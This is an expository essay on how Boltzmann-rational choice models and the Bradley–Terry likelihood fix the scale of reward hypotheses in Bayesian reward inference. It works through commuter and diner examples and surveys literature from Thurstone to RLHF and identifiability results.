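# How noisy-rationality models in Bayesian reward inference fix the scale of reward hypotheses

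## Inferring what someone values from imperfect choices

Reward inference means working out what a person values from their choices. Economists do it when they forecast how many people will ride a train line that has not opened yet. Engineers do it when they want a robot or a language model to pursue a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. Children also do it. In *The Child as Econometrician*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) found that when children use statistical information to learn about other people's preferences, their inferences match those of a simple econometric model.

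People choose imperfectly. They misread the menu, or they are tired, or they would have picked differently an hour later. Inferring values from choices therefore requires a model of people's errors as well as their values. In Bayesian reward inference, the learner (a person or a program) assigns probabilities to several hypotheses about what someone values and updates them after observing each choice. The size of each update depends on how the learner assumes people err.

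### A commuter and two hypotheses

A hypothetical commuter can get to work by train, which is fast but crowded, or by bus, which is slow but always has a free seat. The learner considers two *reward hypotheses*, which are possible accounts of what she values, each giving a number to every outcome. The comfort hypothesis gives the bus 1 and the train 0, and the speed hypothesis does the reverse. Before seeing her travel, the learner has no reason to favour either hypothesis, so it gives each a *prior* probability of one half.

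One morning she takes the bus. The learner needs the *likelihood*, the probability of that choice if a given hypothesis were true. If someone with a preference of this strength follows it 73 per cent of the time, the likelihood of the bus ride is 0.73 on the comfort hypothesis and 0.27 on the speed hypothesis. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the products so that they add up to one. The result is the *posterior*, which here is 0.73 for comfort and 0.27 for speed. A second bus ride raises the posterior for comfort to 0.88. If she then takes the train on the third day, it drops back to 0.73.

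This inference depends on the 73 per cent. If the learner had assumed that the traveller never errs, the first bus ride would have eliminated the speed hypothesis and the train ride on the third day would have eliminated the comfort hypothesis, leaving no hypotheses. So the learner needs a rule that turns the numbers in a hypothesis into probabilities of choice and allows for mistakes.

### The Boltzmann rule

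The usual rule treats the person as *Boltzmann-rational*: she chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its reward. For an option $x$ and a reward hypothesis $r$,

$$P(x \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(x)}}{\sum_{y} e^{\beta r(y)}},$$

where the sum runs over every option $y$ on the menu, including $x$ itself. The name comes from statistical physics, where a formula of the same form gives the chance of finding a system in a state of a given energy.

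The *rationality coefficient*, β, determines how strongly reward differences affect choice. At β = 0, every option is equally likely. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best option, and in the limit of infinite β the person makes no errors. β multiplies the reward, so its value means little on its own. For example, β = 1 describes a careful chooser if rewards run into the hundreds but a careless one if they run from 0 to 1.

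With only two options, A and B, the rule takes a simpler form. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{\beta r(A)}$ gives

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*. The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, applied to the scaled reward difference. It depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to both does not change its value.

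| Scaled difference, β(r(A) − r(B)) | Chance of choosing A | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9%, about 1 in 4 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 4.7%, about 1 in 21 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0045%, about 1 in 22,000 |

The commuter's 73 per cent is the second row, with β = 1 and a difference of 1.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives one justification for using an exponential rather than some other curve. It starts from a person whose choices fall short of the best available reward by an average of ε. Many patterns of choice would produce that average shortfall. The one with the greatest entropy, which builds in no further assumption about how the person chooses, is the Boltzmann rule, with a single value of β for each ε. A larger shortfall means a smaller β.

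That derivation is a good reason to use the rule when one knows only the shortfall, but it covers one menu at a time. A learner who uses the same β for every menu is adding quite a strong assumption. At β = 1, the average loss from choosing between two options is 0.27 when they differ by 1, 0.14 when they differ by 3, and less than 0.0005 when they differ by 10. The person therefore loses less on average from big decisions than from small ones, because the chance of an error falls faster than the loss from an error grows.

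### Where the rule came from

The idea of using noise in judgment to measure things is about a century old. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone noted that people who compare the same two things on different occasions do not always give the same answer. His examples include lifted weights and shades of grey, but also the excellence of handwriting, which has no physical measure. Thurstone supposed that each item produces an impression that fluctuates from one occasion to the next, and that the observer reports whichever impression is higher at the time. Two items that people often rank inconsistently must then lie close together on the scale. The spread of the impressions provides the scale's unit, much as the just noticeable difference (the smallest difference that a person detects with a set probability) had done for physical sensations.

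Thurstone defined his scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal curve. Several people independently found the logistic version. Ernst Zermelo used it for chess players in the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it in 1952. In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Bradley traces his interest to taste tests, where subjects tire quickly and find it easier to judge two samples at a time. In an example from the 1952 work, two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three different diets, five times for each pair. The first taster preferred diet 1 in only one of the ten comparisons that included it. The fitted "worths" for that taster were 0.0526 for diet 1 and 0.4737 for each of the others, a ratio of one to nine, so the estimated chance of preferring diet 2 to diet 1 is 90 per cent. The corresponding scaled reward difference is the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2.

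Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, report that the normal and logistic curves usually give very similar fits. This similarity holds in the middle of the curve, where most of the data lie, but not in the tails. If a normal curve is stretched to match the logistic one in the middle, a scaled difference of 10 leaves a chance of error of about two in a billion, against one in 22,000 for the logistic curve. The choice of curve therefore matters for a learner considering hypotheses under which a great deal is at stake, because those hypotheses imply large scaled differences.

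Hamilton and colleagues collect about two dozen derivations of the Bradley–Terry model. The one that extends most directly to choices among more than two options comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce, who proposed the choice axiom in 1959. The axiom implies that the relative chances of choosing two options do not depend on what else is available. If a diner picks soup twice as often as salad, adding a sandwich to the menu leaves the ratio at two to one. Each option therefore has a positive worth, and the chance of choosing it is its worth divided by the total worth of all the options. Writing each worth as $e^{\beta r}$ gives the Boltzmann rule.

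That last step only changes the notation. It replaces worths, which matter only through their ratios, with rewards, which matter only through their differences. Multiplying every worth by ten just adds a constant to every reward, so it differs from multiplying every reward by ten, although both can be called a "change of scale". The axiom also gives no reason for a learner to average the logarithm of the worth rather than the worth itself.

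Economics got the rule from Daniel McFadden. Economists call it conditional logit, the name used in the title of his working paper *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). In Access Magazine, McFadden recalls drawing on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak to model how people travel, then testing the result on the BART rail system around San Francisco before it opened. The official forecast gave BART about 15 per cent of work trips. McFadden's team forecast 6.3 per cent, and the figure in 1975 was 6.2. McFadden adds that they were partly right for the wrong reasons, because they had overestimated how far people would walk to a station. In this model, though, the randomness comes from differences in taste between travellers, each of whom may be choosing perfectly well. The same formula would also describe one person who wavers, so a fitted β can be read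 as a measure of error only if the learner has some other reason to think the randomness comes from error.

### From travel surveys to reward learning

Ramachandran and Amir introduced the rule to Bayesian reward inference in 2007, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning means recovering a reward function from the behaviour of an expert who acts over many steps. Because an action may bring reward only later, they use in the exponential the total reward the expert can expect from taking the action and acting optimally from then on. They multiply this total by a parameter α, which plays the role of β and which they describe as the degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. The prior, the likelihood and the posterior work as they did for the commuter, except that the hypotheses are all the possible assignments of reward to the states of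 the world. There are too many of these to list, so the learner has to sample from them.

Ten years later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the two-option case at a much larger scale. The researchers showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a program playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. A neural network then learned to predict a reward for each moment of a clip, so that the difference between two clips' total rewards gave the probability that a person would prefer one to the other. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other. Their basic formula has no β because the scale of the network's output absorbs it. A difference of 1 in total predicted reward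 therefore always corresponds to a 73 per cent chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring clip.

Later work often cites this paper as a founding reference for the method that developers went on to use on language models, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023). With language models, people compare two written answers to the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the Bradley–Terry model remains one of the most widely used ways to turn these comparisons into rewards.

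Jeon and colleagues treat demonstrations, comparisons and physical corrections, such as pushing a robot's arm away from a vase, as choices from a menu, which may be explicit or implicit. In a comparison, the menu is the two clips on the screen. In a demonstration, it is every path the person could have shown. In a correction, it is every push the person could have given, and the learner evaluates each push by the path the robot would have followed after it. The learner applies the Boltzmann rule to each menu and multiplies the resulting likelihoods, using a separate β for each kind of feedback if necessary. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the learner has to guess an implicit menu, and that a wrong guess can spoil the inference.

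### When the size of a reward changes a decision

We can write a reward hypothesis as $r = c\,u$, where the *shape* $u$ is the pattern of relative values and the *scale* $c$ is a positive number. The comfort hypothesis has the shape "bus 1, train 0" and, so far, a scale of 1. At a scale of 10, the bus is worth 10 and the train is still worth 0. The *stakes*, meaning the size of the reward differences that a hypothesis assigns to the options in a choice, are then ten times as high.

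If a learner is certain of one reward hypothesis, the scale of that hypothesis does not affect what the learner should do. Multiplying a reward function by ten multiplies the expected reward of every plan by ten, so the best plan stays the best. In an experiment on which kind of feedback to ask for, Jeon and colleagues can therefore restrict their candidate rewards to vectors of length one and describe reward functions as scale invariant. They also treat each answer as free of error, so only the order of the rewards counts as evidence.

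A learner who is uncertain about the reward has to act on a *mixture*, the average of the reward hypotheses weighted by their posterior probabilities. Ramachandran and Amir prove that maximising this mixture minimises the expected loss, under the posterior, relative to the best plan for the true reward. The proof uses the fact that the value of any fixed plan is linear in the rewards, so averaging that value over the hypotheses gives the same number as evaluating the plan once on the average reward.

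Suppose the learner has to buy the commuter a monthly pass after seeing only the first bus ride. The posterior is 0.73 for comfort and 0.27 for speed. The table keeps those probabilities fixed and changes only the scales.

| Scale of comfort hypothesis | Scale of speed hypothesis | Average reward, bus pass | Average reward, train pass | Learner buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | bus |
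| 10 | 10 | 7.3 | 2.7 | bus |
| 1 | 10 | 0.73 | 2.7 | train |

Multiplying both hypotheses by ten doesn't change the decision, and Ramachandran and Amir rely on this when they rescale the mean reward after computing it. Multiplying only one reverses the decision, even though the learner's beliefs about the commuter's tastes haven't changed and each hypothesis alone still recommends the same pass. At ten times the scale, the speed hypothesis would determine the decision whenever its probability exceeded one in eleven.

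One way to deal with this is to fix the sizes of the reward hypotheses by convention. Christiano and colleagues train several reward predictors on resampled data, normalise each one separately, and then average them, so that no predictor dominates just because its numbers are large. Another convention is to scale each reward vector to length one. Either may be sensible engineering, but a different normalisation would give different weights, and sometimes a different decision. If the learner uses the Boltzmann rule, however, the size of the rewards already affects the likelihood, because it determines how consistent the person's choices should be. What, then, sets the relative sizes of the hypotheses in the mixture?

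## How the likelihood sets the size of each hypothesis

If the learner fixes β in advance, it can use choice data to infer the scale of the reward along with its shape. Two hypotheses with the same shape but different scales rank the commuter's options the same way but predict different error rates, so her errors are evidence about the scale.

### Twenty mornings

Suppose the commuter chooses between the bus and the train on 20 mornings and takes the bus 17 times. Under the comfort hypothesis with an unknown scale $c$, the bus is worth $c$ more than the train. Her three train rides are then *contrary choices*, meaning choices of the option that the hypothesis ranks lower. The Bradley–Terry model gives each bus ride the probability $\sigma(\beta c)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and gives each train ride the rest. If the choices are independent, $n$ choices with $k$ contrary ones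 have the likelihood

$$L(c) = \sigma(\beta c)^{\,n-k}\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\beta c)\bigr)^{k}.$$

To find the scale that makes the record most probable, take the logarithm and differentiate. The derivative of $\ln\sigma(x)$ is $1-\sigma(x)$ and that of $\ln(1-\sigma(x))$ is $-\sigma(x)$, so

$$\frac{d\ln L}{dc} = \beta\bigl[(n-k)(1-\sigma(\beta c)) - k\,\sigma(\beta c)\bigr] = \beta\bigl[(n-k) - n\,\sigma(\beta c)\bigr].$$

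This is zero when $\sigma(\beta c) = (n-k)/n$, that is, when the model expects exactly the share of agreeing choices that the learner has seen. Solving for the scale gives

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{n-k}{k}.$$

The slope always falls as $c$ grows, so there is a single peak. If more than half of the choices are contrary, the formula gives a negative number. The opposite shape then fits better, and the original shape fits best at a scale close to zero.

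For the commuter, the *fitted product* βc, the rationality coefficient times the scale, is $\ln(17/3) \approx 1.73$. With β = 1 the fitted scale is 1.73, and with β = 0.1 it is 17.3. Both pairs of values give the 20 choices the same probability because, as *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) points out, a very rational agent with little at stake behaves like an irrational one with a lot at stake. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) notes that earlier work often leaves the coefficient out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1.

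Twenty choices give only a rough estimate of the product. The likelihood stays above a tenth of its peak for products from about 0.55 to 3.4, a sixfold range. With 200 choices and the same error rate, the range narrows to between 1.3 and 2.2.

Researchers who simulate human choices use the same link in the other direction. They choose how consistent the choices should be and derive the reward scale from that. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), the simulated tasks had rewards of very different sizes, so the researchers rescaled each reward until the average Bradley–Terry preference probability was 0.9. If every comparison had the same reward difference, that target would mean a scaled difference of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the effect of doubling the noise, which is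 the same as halving β. Every reward difference then counts for half as much, so people who used to get a comparison right 90 per cent of the time get it right only 75 per cent of the time.

### What an error costs

With β = 1 and a scale of 1, the expected number of train rides in 20 mornings is about five, so three are unremarkable. At a scale of 100, each train ride has a probability of about 4 in $10^{44}$. Observing three train rides in 20 mornings is therefore about $10^{126}$ times less likely at a scale of 100 than at a scale of 1.

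If the commuter had taken the bus on all 20 mornings, the larger scale would have fit the data better instead. That record has a probability of 0.0019 at a scale of 1 and almost exactly 1 at a scale of 100, so it is about 526 times more likely at the larger scale.

| Scale (β = 1) | Likelihood with 3 contrary choices, relative to its peak | Likelihood with no contrary choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.0019 |
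| 1.73 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 10 | $4 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.999 |
| 100 | $2 \times 10^{-127}$ | 1.000 |

It would be wrong to say, then, that the Boltzmann rule penalises high stakes. Errors penalise high stakes, while consistency favours them.

Raising the scale can lower the likelihood far more than it can raise it. At a scale of zero, every choice has a probability of one half, so raising the scale can at most double the probability of a choice that agrees with the hypothesis. The 17 bus rides can therefore increase the likelihood by a factor of at most $2^{17}$, or 131,072. The probability of a contrary choice can shrink without limit, because it is roughly $e^{-\beta c}$ once βc is large. A single train ride cancels the largest possible gain from the 17 bus rides once βc passes about 12.5.

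In a closely related result, Ghosal and colleagues prove that if the person makes even one suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as β rises with the reward held fixed. Since β and the scale enter the likelihood only as a product, raising the scale with β fixed has the same effect. A learner can therefore reject a high-stakes hypothesis even when it is true. If the commuter did value the bus at 100 but sometimes walked to the wrong stop out of habit, a learner with β = 1 would still reject the scale of 100. Whether the rejection is a mistake depends on whether people err less when more is at stake, which is an assumption built into the model.

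The penalty also depends heavily on β. With β = 0.1, the three train rides make the scale of 100 about 20 million times less likely than the scale of 1. A learner's strong prior belief in high stakes could outweigh that factor, but could hardly outweigh $10^{126}$.

### Why one contrary choice stops large scales dominating

In a mixture, each scale counts in proportion to its probability times its size, so a low probability may not make a large scale harmless. Larger scales count for less only if their probability falls faster than their size grows.

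When the learner averages over all the scales of one shape, the result is that shape multiplied by the posterior mean scale. Up to a normalising constant, each scale contributes its prior probability times $c\,L(c)$ to that mean. If the record includes at least one contrary choice, the likelihood cannot exceed the probability of that choice alone, which is $1/(1+e^{\beta c})$ and so is less than $e^{-\beta c}$. The factor $c\,L(c)$ is therefore below $c\,e^{-\beta c}$, which rises until $c = 1/\beta$ and falls from there on:

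$$c\,e^{-\beta c} \;\le\; \frac{1}{e\beta}.$$

With β = 1, the ceiling is about 0.37. A *proper* prior is one whose probabilities add up to one, so under any proper prior the contributions add up to no more than the same ceiling. Dividing by the overall probability of the record, which is a positive number, gives a finite posterior mean. This works even for a prior so generous to large scales that its own mean is infinite. (The ceiling applies before the division, so the posterior mean itself can be larger than $1/(e\beta)$.)

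The argument requires at least one contrary choice. The likelihood of $n$ agreeing choices lies between $2^{-n}$ and 1 at every scale, so it can shrink the contribution of large scales by at most a factor of $2^n$. The posterior mean is then finite only if the prior mean is.

Suppose the possible scales are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on without end, with prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Each scale adds 1 to the prior mean, so the prior mean is infinite. Suppose also that β = 1 and the commuter makes one journey. If she takes the bus, the contributions before normalization are 0.88, 0.98, 0.9997 and then values ever closer to 1, so the posterior mean is still infinite. If she takes the train, they are 0.119, 0.018, 0.0003 and practically nothing after that, and the posterior mean is 2.14, close to the smallest possible scale.

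Ghosh, Li and Mitra (2015), in *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression*, prove a more general version. Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome by applying the logistic function to a weighted sum of predictors. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which the shape difference is the only predictor and βc is its weight. Their priors are Cauchy distributions, whose tails are so heavy that they have no mean. They show that the posterior mean of a weight exists if and only if the sign of its predictor alone does not perfectly separate the two outcomes. For a single reward hypothesis, the separation is perfect exactly when there are no contrary choices. They prove the same condition for regression that uses Thurstone's normal curve instead of the logistic function.

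Even where the means exist, they can be large. Ghosh and colleagues warn that if several predictors together sort the data perfectly, weights drawn from the posterior under a Cauchy prior can be unusually large. They recommend priors with lighter tails, such as the normal distribution.

For a person who makes at least one contrary choice, though, the fitted scale stays modest. One contrary choice in 1,000 gives a fitted product of 6.9, and one in a million gives 13.8. A fitted product of 100 would require about $3 \times 10^{43}$ choices with only one contrary choice among them. So with β = 1 and a shape difference of 1, no realistic amount of data from a fallible person would lead the learner to fit a scale of 100.

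A contrary choice limits the scale of only the hypotheses it contradicts. A train ride limits the comfort hypothesis but not the speed hypothesis, which it fits. The limit also depends on the shape difference $d$ that the hypothesis assigns to the options in the contrary choice, because the ceiling is $1/(e\beta d)$. An error with $d = 0.01$ leaves a ceiling a hundred times higher than an error with $d = 1$, so an error between options with nearly equal rewards under the hypothesis provides little information about the scale.

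### Menus with more than two options

The same calculation works for a menu of any length. Let $x_i$ be the option that the person picks on occasion $i$, and let the inner sum run over every option $y$ on that occasion's menu. The Boltzmann rule gives

$$\ln L(c) = \sum_i \Bigl[\beta c\,u(x_i) - \ln\sum_{y} e^{\beta c\,u(y)}\Bigr].$$

Differentiating the second term gives the average of $u$ over the menu, with each option weighted by the probability that the model assigns to it. Call this average $E_i[u]$. Then

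$$\frac{d\ln L}{dc} = \beta\sum_i \bigl(u(x_i) - E_i[u]\bigr).$$

The likelihood peaks where the model's expected reward equals the observed average reward. For example, the average of $u$ over the commuter's 20 journeys is 0.85, and the expected value of $u$ under the model is 0.85 when βc is 1.73.

When a menu has more than two options, different sets of choices can give the same fitted product. Suppose a diner's reward hypothesis has the shape "soup 1, salad 0.5, sandwich 0", and in ten lunches the diner has soup six times, salad three times and a sandwich once. The average reward is 0.75, and the fitted product is 1.67. The model then predicts soup 62 per cent of the time, salad 27 per cent and a sandwich 12 per cent (rounded), close to the observed 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Seven soups, one salad and two sandwiches would also average 0.75 and so give the same fitted product. For fixed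 menus, the fitted product depends only on the total reward the diner gives up, and two salads give up as much as one sandwich.

The likelihood peaks at a finite, positive scale if the diner sometimes chooses something other than the best option but still does better on average than someone picking at random. If the diner always chooses soup, the best option, the likelihood keeps rising with the scale and never peaks.

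Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this condition to one of the larger sets of options in the early literature, the routes through the road network around Pittsburgh. They collected location data from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. A route's reward is a weighted sum of its counts. The slope of the log-likelihood for each weight is the observed count minus the expected count, so where the likelihood peaks, the model's routes have as many hard left turns on average as the real ones. When all the counts match, the average reward matches too. On trips held out from training, the fitted model's most likely route covered 79 per cent of the distance actually driven, against 72 per cent for a model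 that picks the fastest route.

The formula of Ziebart and colleagues has no separate β, so their weights already include it. To present the results, they converted the weights to seconds by fixing the speed of interstate driving at 65 miles per hour, which lets readers compare a hard left turn with a mile of local road. The conversion removes the information in the weights about how consistently the drivers avoided low-reward routes.

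With 22 weights, the learner estimates the shape of the reward as well as its scale, and a single contrary choice may no longer be enough to keep the estimate finite. The simplest case gives every outcome its own free reward. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) explains that if one outcome wins all its comparisons, its best-fitting reward is infinite, however often the other outcomes beat one another. Ford gave the exact condition for a finite and unique estimate in 1957, and *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) restates it. If an arrow is drawn from the winner to the loser of each comparison, it must be possible to get from any outcome to any other by following arrows. For example, three choices are enough if the commuter picks the bus over the train, the train over the bicycle and the bicycle over the bus.

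### Why poor fit shrinks a hypothesis twice

So far the competing hypotheses have had the same shape. When their shapes differ, each shape gets its own fitted scale, and the one that describes the person's choices less well gets the smaller scale.

Suppose the commuter chooses between a new pair of routes on each of ten mornings. On four mornings, one route is both more comfortable and quicker, and she takes it. On the other six, one route is more comfortable and the other is quicker, and she picks the more comfortable route four times and the quicker one twice. The comfort hypothesis agrees with eight of the ten choices and the speed hypothesis with six. For simplicity, assume that each hypothesis assigns a shape difference of 1 to every choice and that the learner starts with equal priors.

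| | Comfort | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that agree | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Fitted product | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| Likelihood at the fitted product | 0.0067 | 0.0012 |
| Posterior weight | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Weight × fitted product | 1.18 | 0.06 |

The speed hypothesis loses influence both because its posterior weight is lower and because its fitted scale is smaller. Speed has a posterior probability of 15 per cent, so comfort is less than six times as probable, but comfort counts about 19 times as much in a later decision where the two hypotheses disagree.

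Fitting a separate scale to each hypothesis makes speed more probable relative to comfort. If both scales had been 1, with β = 1, comfort would have been 7.4 times as probable as speed. The fitted scales reduce that ratio to 5.6, because speed's scale is now the one that best fits its record. But they also make speed's rewards less than a third the size of comfort's, which more than cancels the gain in probability.

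A fully Bayesian learner would average over all scales instead of picking the best one. If every scale up to 100 is equally likely at the start, again with β = 1, comfort has a posterior probability of 0.90 and a posterior mean scale of 1.63, while speed has 0.10 and 0.74. Comfort then counts about 20 times as much as speed, so using the fitted scales gives nearly the right answer here.

The fitted product goes to zero as agreement falls to half. A hypothesis that matches five choices out of ten therefore has no influence on the decision at its fitted scale, whatever its prior probability.

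Fitting the scale separately also makes comparisons between shapes fair, since a good shape at a bad scale can have a very low likelihood. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) does this with 1,812 human preferences between short stretches of behaviour. It compares two accounts of what people judge: the sum of the rewards in each stretch, and how far each stretch falls short of the best possible behaviour. Each account was fitted with its own scaling factor, so their ranking doesn't depend on the units in which either expresses reward. The prediction error on held-out preferences was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for shortfall, against 0.69 for guessing.

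In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) deliberately built this kind of double reduction into a robot arm that learned from a person how to carry a cup. Its hypotheses were sets of weights on three features: efficient motion, keeping the cup close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. They scaled every set of weights to length one and let the robot infer β along with the weights, so β played the role that the scale plays above. One of the planning rules they propose multiplies each hypothesis by both its β and its probability. They reason that the robot should prioritize the parts of the task it is most certain about.

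They tested the method on three demonstrations. When a simulated demonstrator kept the cup as close to the table as possible, the robot put most of its probability on the correct weights with the highest available β. When a real person tried to do the same but was less exact, the robot still found the correct weights, but with a lower β. In the third demonstration, the simulated demonstrator kept the cup away from the person's body, which was not one of the robot's features. The robot spread its probability almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

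The third case shows that a small fitted product can result from a wrong hypothesis. The low β there means that none of the robot's hypotheses described what the demonstrator was doing. It cannot mean that the demonstrator was careless or cared only a little, because the demonstration was perfect. The same could be true of the commuter. If the speed hypothesis is correct, agreement on six mornings out of ten does suggest that her preference for speed is weak relative to her noise. But if she wants to sit with a friend who takes various routes, the small scale only shows that speed describes her badly. The second reduction is therefore well founded when the hypothesis is true, but when it is false, the reduction only adds a further penalty for poor fit to the one that Bayes' rule already applies.

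A learner can avoid the second reduction by fixing the size of every hypothesis by hand while keeping β constant. Brown, Coleman and colleagues did this for Atari games in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020). They inferred rewards from ranked demonstrations with the Bradley–Terry likelihood and scaled the weights to length one before comparing ways of playing. The rankings came from the true game scores and contained no errors, so without this scaling, larger weights would always have increased the likelihood of a hypothesis that matched all of them.

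Hypotheses with weights of equal length can still have unequal stakes. In the game Beam Rider, Brown and colleagues tested a policy that does nothing. Its average predicted return over the posterior was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four trained players, although its true score was zero. The do-nothing policy survived for almost 100,000 steps, about 34 times as long as the best player, so a small predicted reward at each step could add up to a large total. In Breakout, a policy that never releases the ball similarly had a predicted return of 41.2. Brown and colleagues then added a demonstration of this policy at the bottom of the ranking and one of a strong player at the top. The predicted return for never releasing the ball fell to −5.0.

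## What choices reveal and what must be assumed

The commuter's 20 mornings left the scale uncertain partly because there were so few of them. More mornings would narrow the estimate, but some things would remain uncertain however many the learner observed. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* applies the term to reward learning. It calls a model of preference identifiable if unlimited preferences generated by that model would let a learner recover a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. Surprisingly, more is identifiable if the person makes mistakes.

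### Errors carry information about magnitude

Suppose first that the commuter never errs, and that she prefers the bus to her bicycle and the bicycle to the train. If the bus is worth 1 and the train 0, the bicycle could be worth 0.9 or 0.1, and repeating these choices would not show which. The difference matters once outcomes are uncertain. A stop where the bus and the train are equally likely to arrive first has an expected reward of 0.5, which is more than a bicycle worth 0.1 but less than one worth 0.9. If the commuter is instead Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the learner can distinguish the two values by how often she chooses each option. She takes the bus over the bicycle 71 per cent of the time if the bicycle is worth 0.1 and 52 per cent of the time if it is worth 0.9.

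*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves general versions of this for people who compare trajectories (sequences of states and actions) by their total discounted reward. The theorems assume unlimited data and, where choice is noisy, a known β. Each one describes the changes to the true reward function that would not affect what the learner observes. The simplest is *scaling*, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. *Masking* changes the reward of steps that never occur, either because they are impossible or because no trajectory reaches them from a permitted start. *Potential shaping* assigns a number to each state, adds it to the reward on arrival (discounted to match) and subtracts it on departure. If the commuter gains 5 for reaching the station and loses 5 for leaving it,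 her total for the day stays the same. Over a complete trajectory, everything cancels except the number subtracted on leaving the starting state. If every starting state has the same number, all the totals shift by the same amount and comparisons between them stay the same.

| What the learner observes | Changes to the reward that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| Exact total reward of every complete trajectory | Shaping, if starting states have the number zero; masking of unreachable steps |
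| Boltzmann comparisons of fragments | Masking of impossible steps |
| Boltzmann comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping, if starting states share a number; masking of unreachable steps |
| Errorless comparisons of fragments | Scaling and masking of impossible steps; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zeros at zero |
| Errorless comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping, if starting states share a number; scaling; masking of unreachable steps; possibly more |
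| Errorless choices between gambles over complete trajectories | Shaping, if starting states share a number; scaling; masking of unreachable steps |

A fragment is a stretch of trajectory of any finite length, including zero. Comparisons of fragments are so informative because the person can compare a single step with no step, which fixes the zero point of the reward. Noisy comparisons of fragments reveal strictly more than errorless ones, but Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on the learner seeing each pair often enough to know the choice probability precisely. Many other kinds of noise would not reveal the size of differences in reward. For example, a commuter who erred one time in ten, however large the difference, would reveal only how the fragments rank.

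In the last row of the table, an errorless commuter who chooses between gambles reveals whether the bicycle is worth 0.9 or 0.1, because the learner can look for the odds at which she switches. The learner can therefore infer relative magnitudes without noise, but needs noise to fix the overall scale, since no errorless choice in the table does so.

A further limit of demonstrations is that the learner can recover a Boltzmann-rational person's reward from them only up to potential shaping and a redistribution of reward among an action's possible outcomes. Suppose a commuter's bus is late half the time. A reward of 1 for any bus ride predicts the same behaviour as a reward of 2 for a punctual ride and 0 for a late one. If the bus company then improves its timekeeping, the two rewards imply different benefits to the commuter, and her earlier behaviour can't show which is right.

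### Only the product, and not even its sign

In the Boltzmann rows of the table, the scale appears identified only because the theorems assume β is known. If β is unknown, the data determine only the fitted product βc, as on the 20 mornings. A learner who assumes the wrong β recovers rewards that are systematically the wrong size, as *Blind Inverse Game Theory* points out. Collecting several kinds of feedback doesn't solve this if each has its own unknown β. The learner then finds out how reliable one kind is relative to another, but still can't determine the scale.

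Researchers can separate the two factors by convention. In *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a person's reward is a weighted sum of several components, with non-negative weights that add up to one. If the fitted coefficients are 3 and 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and β is 4. That answer is unique only because the weights must add up to one. Scaling them to length one instead would give weights of 0.95 and 0.32 and a β of 3.2 from the same data. Even the coefficients are identifiable only if the choices vary enough. If the comfortable route were always the quick one too, by the same margin, the data would fix only the sum of the two coefficients. Similarly, *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that learned rewards are comparable only between items that similar training comparisons connect.

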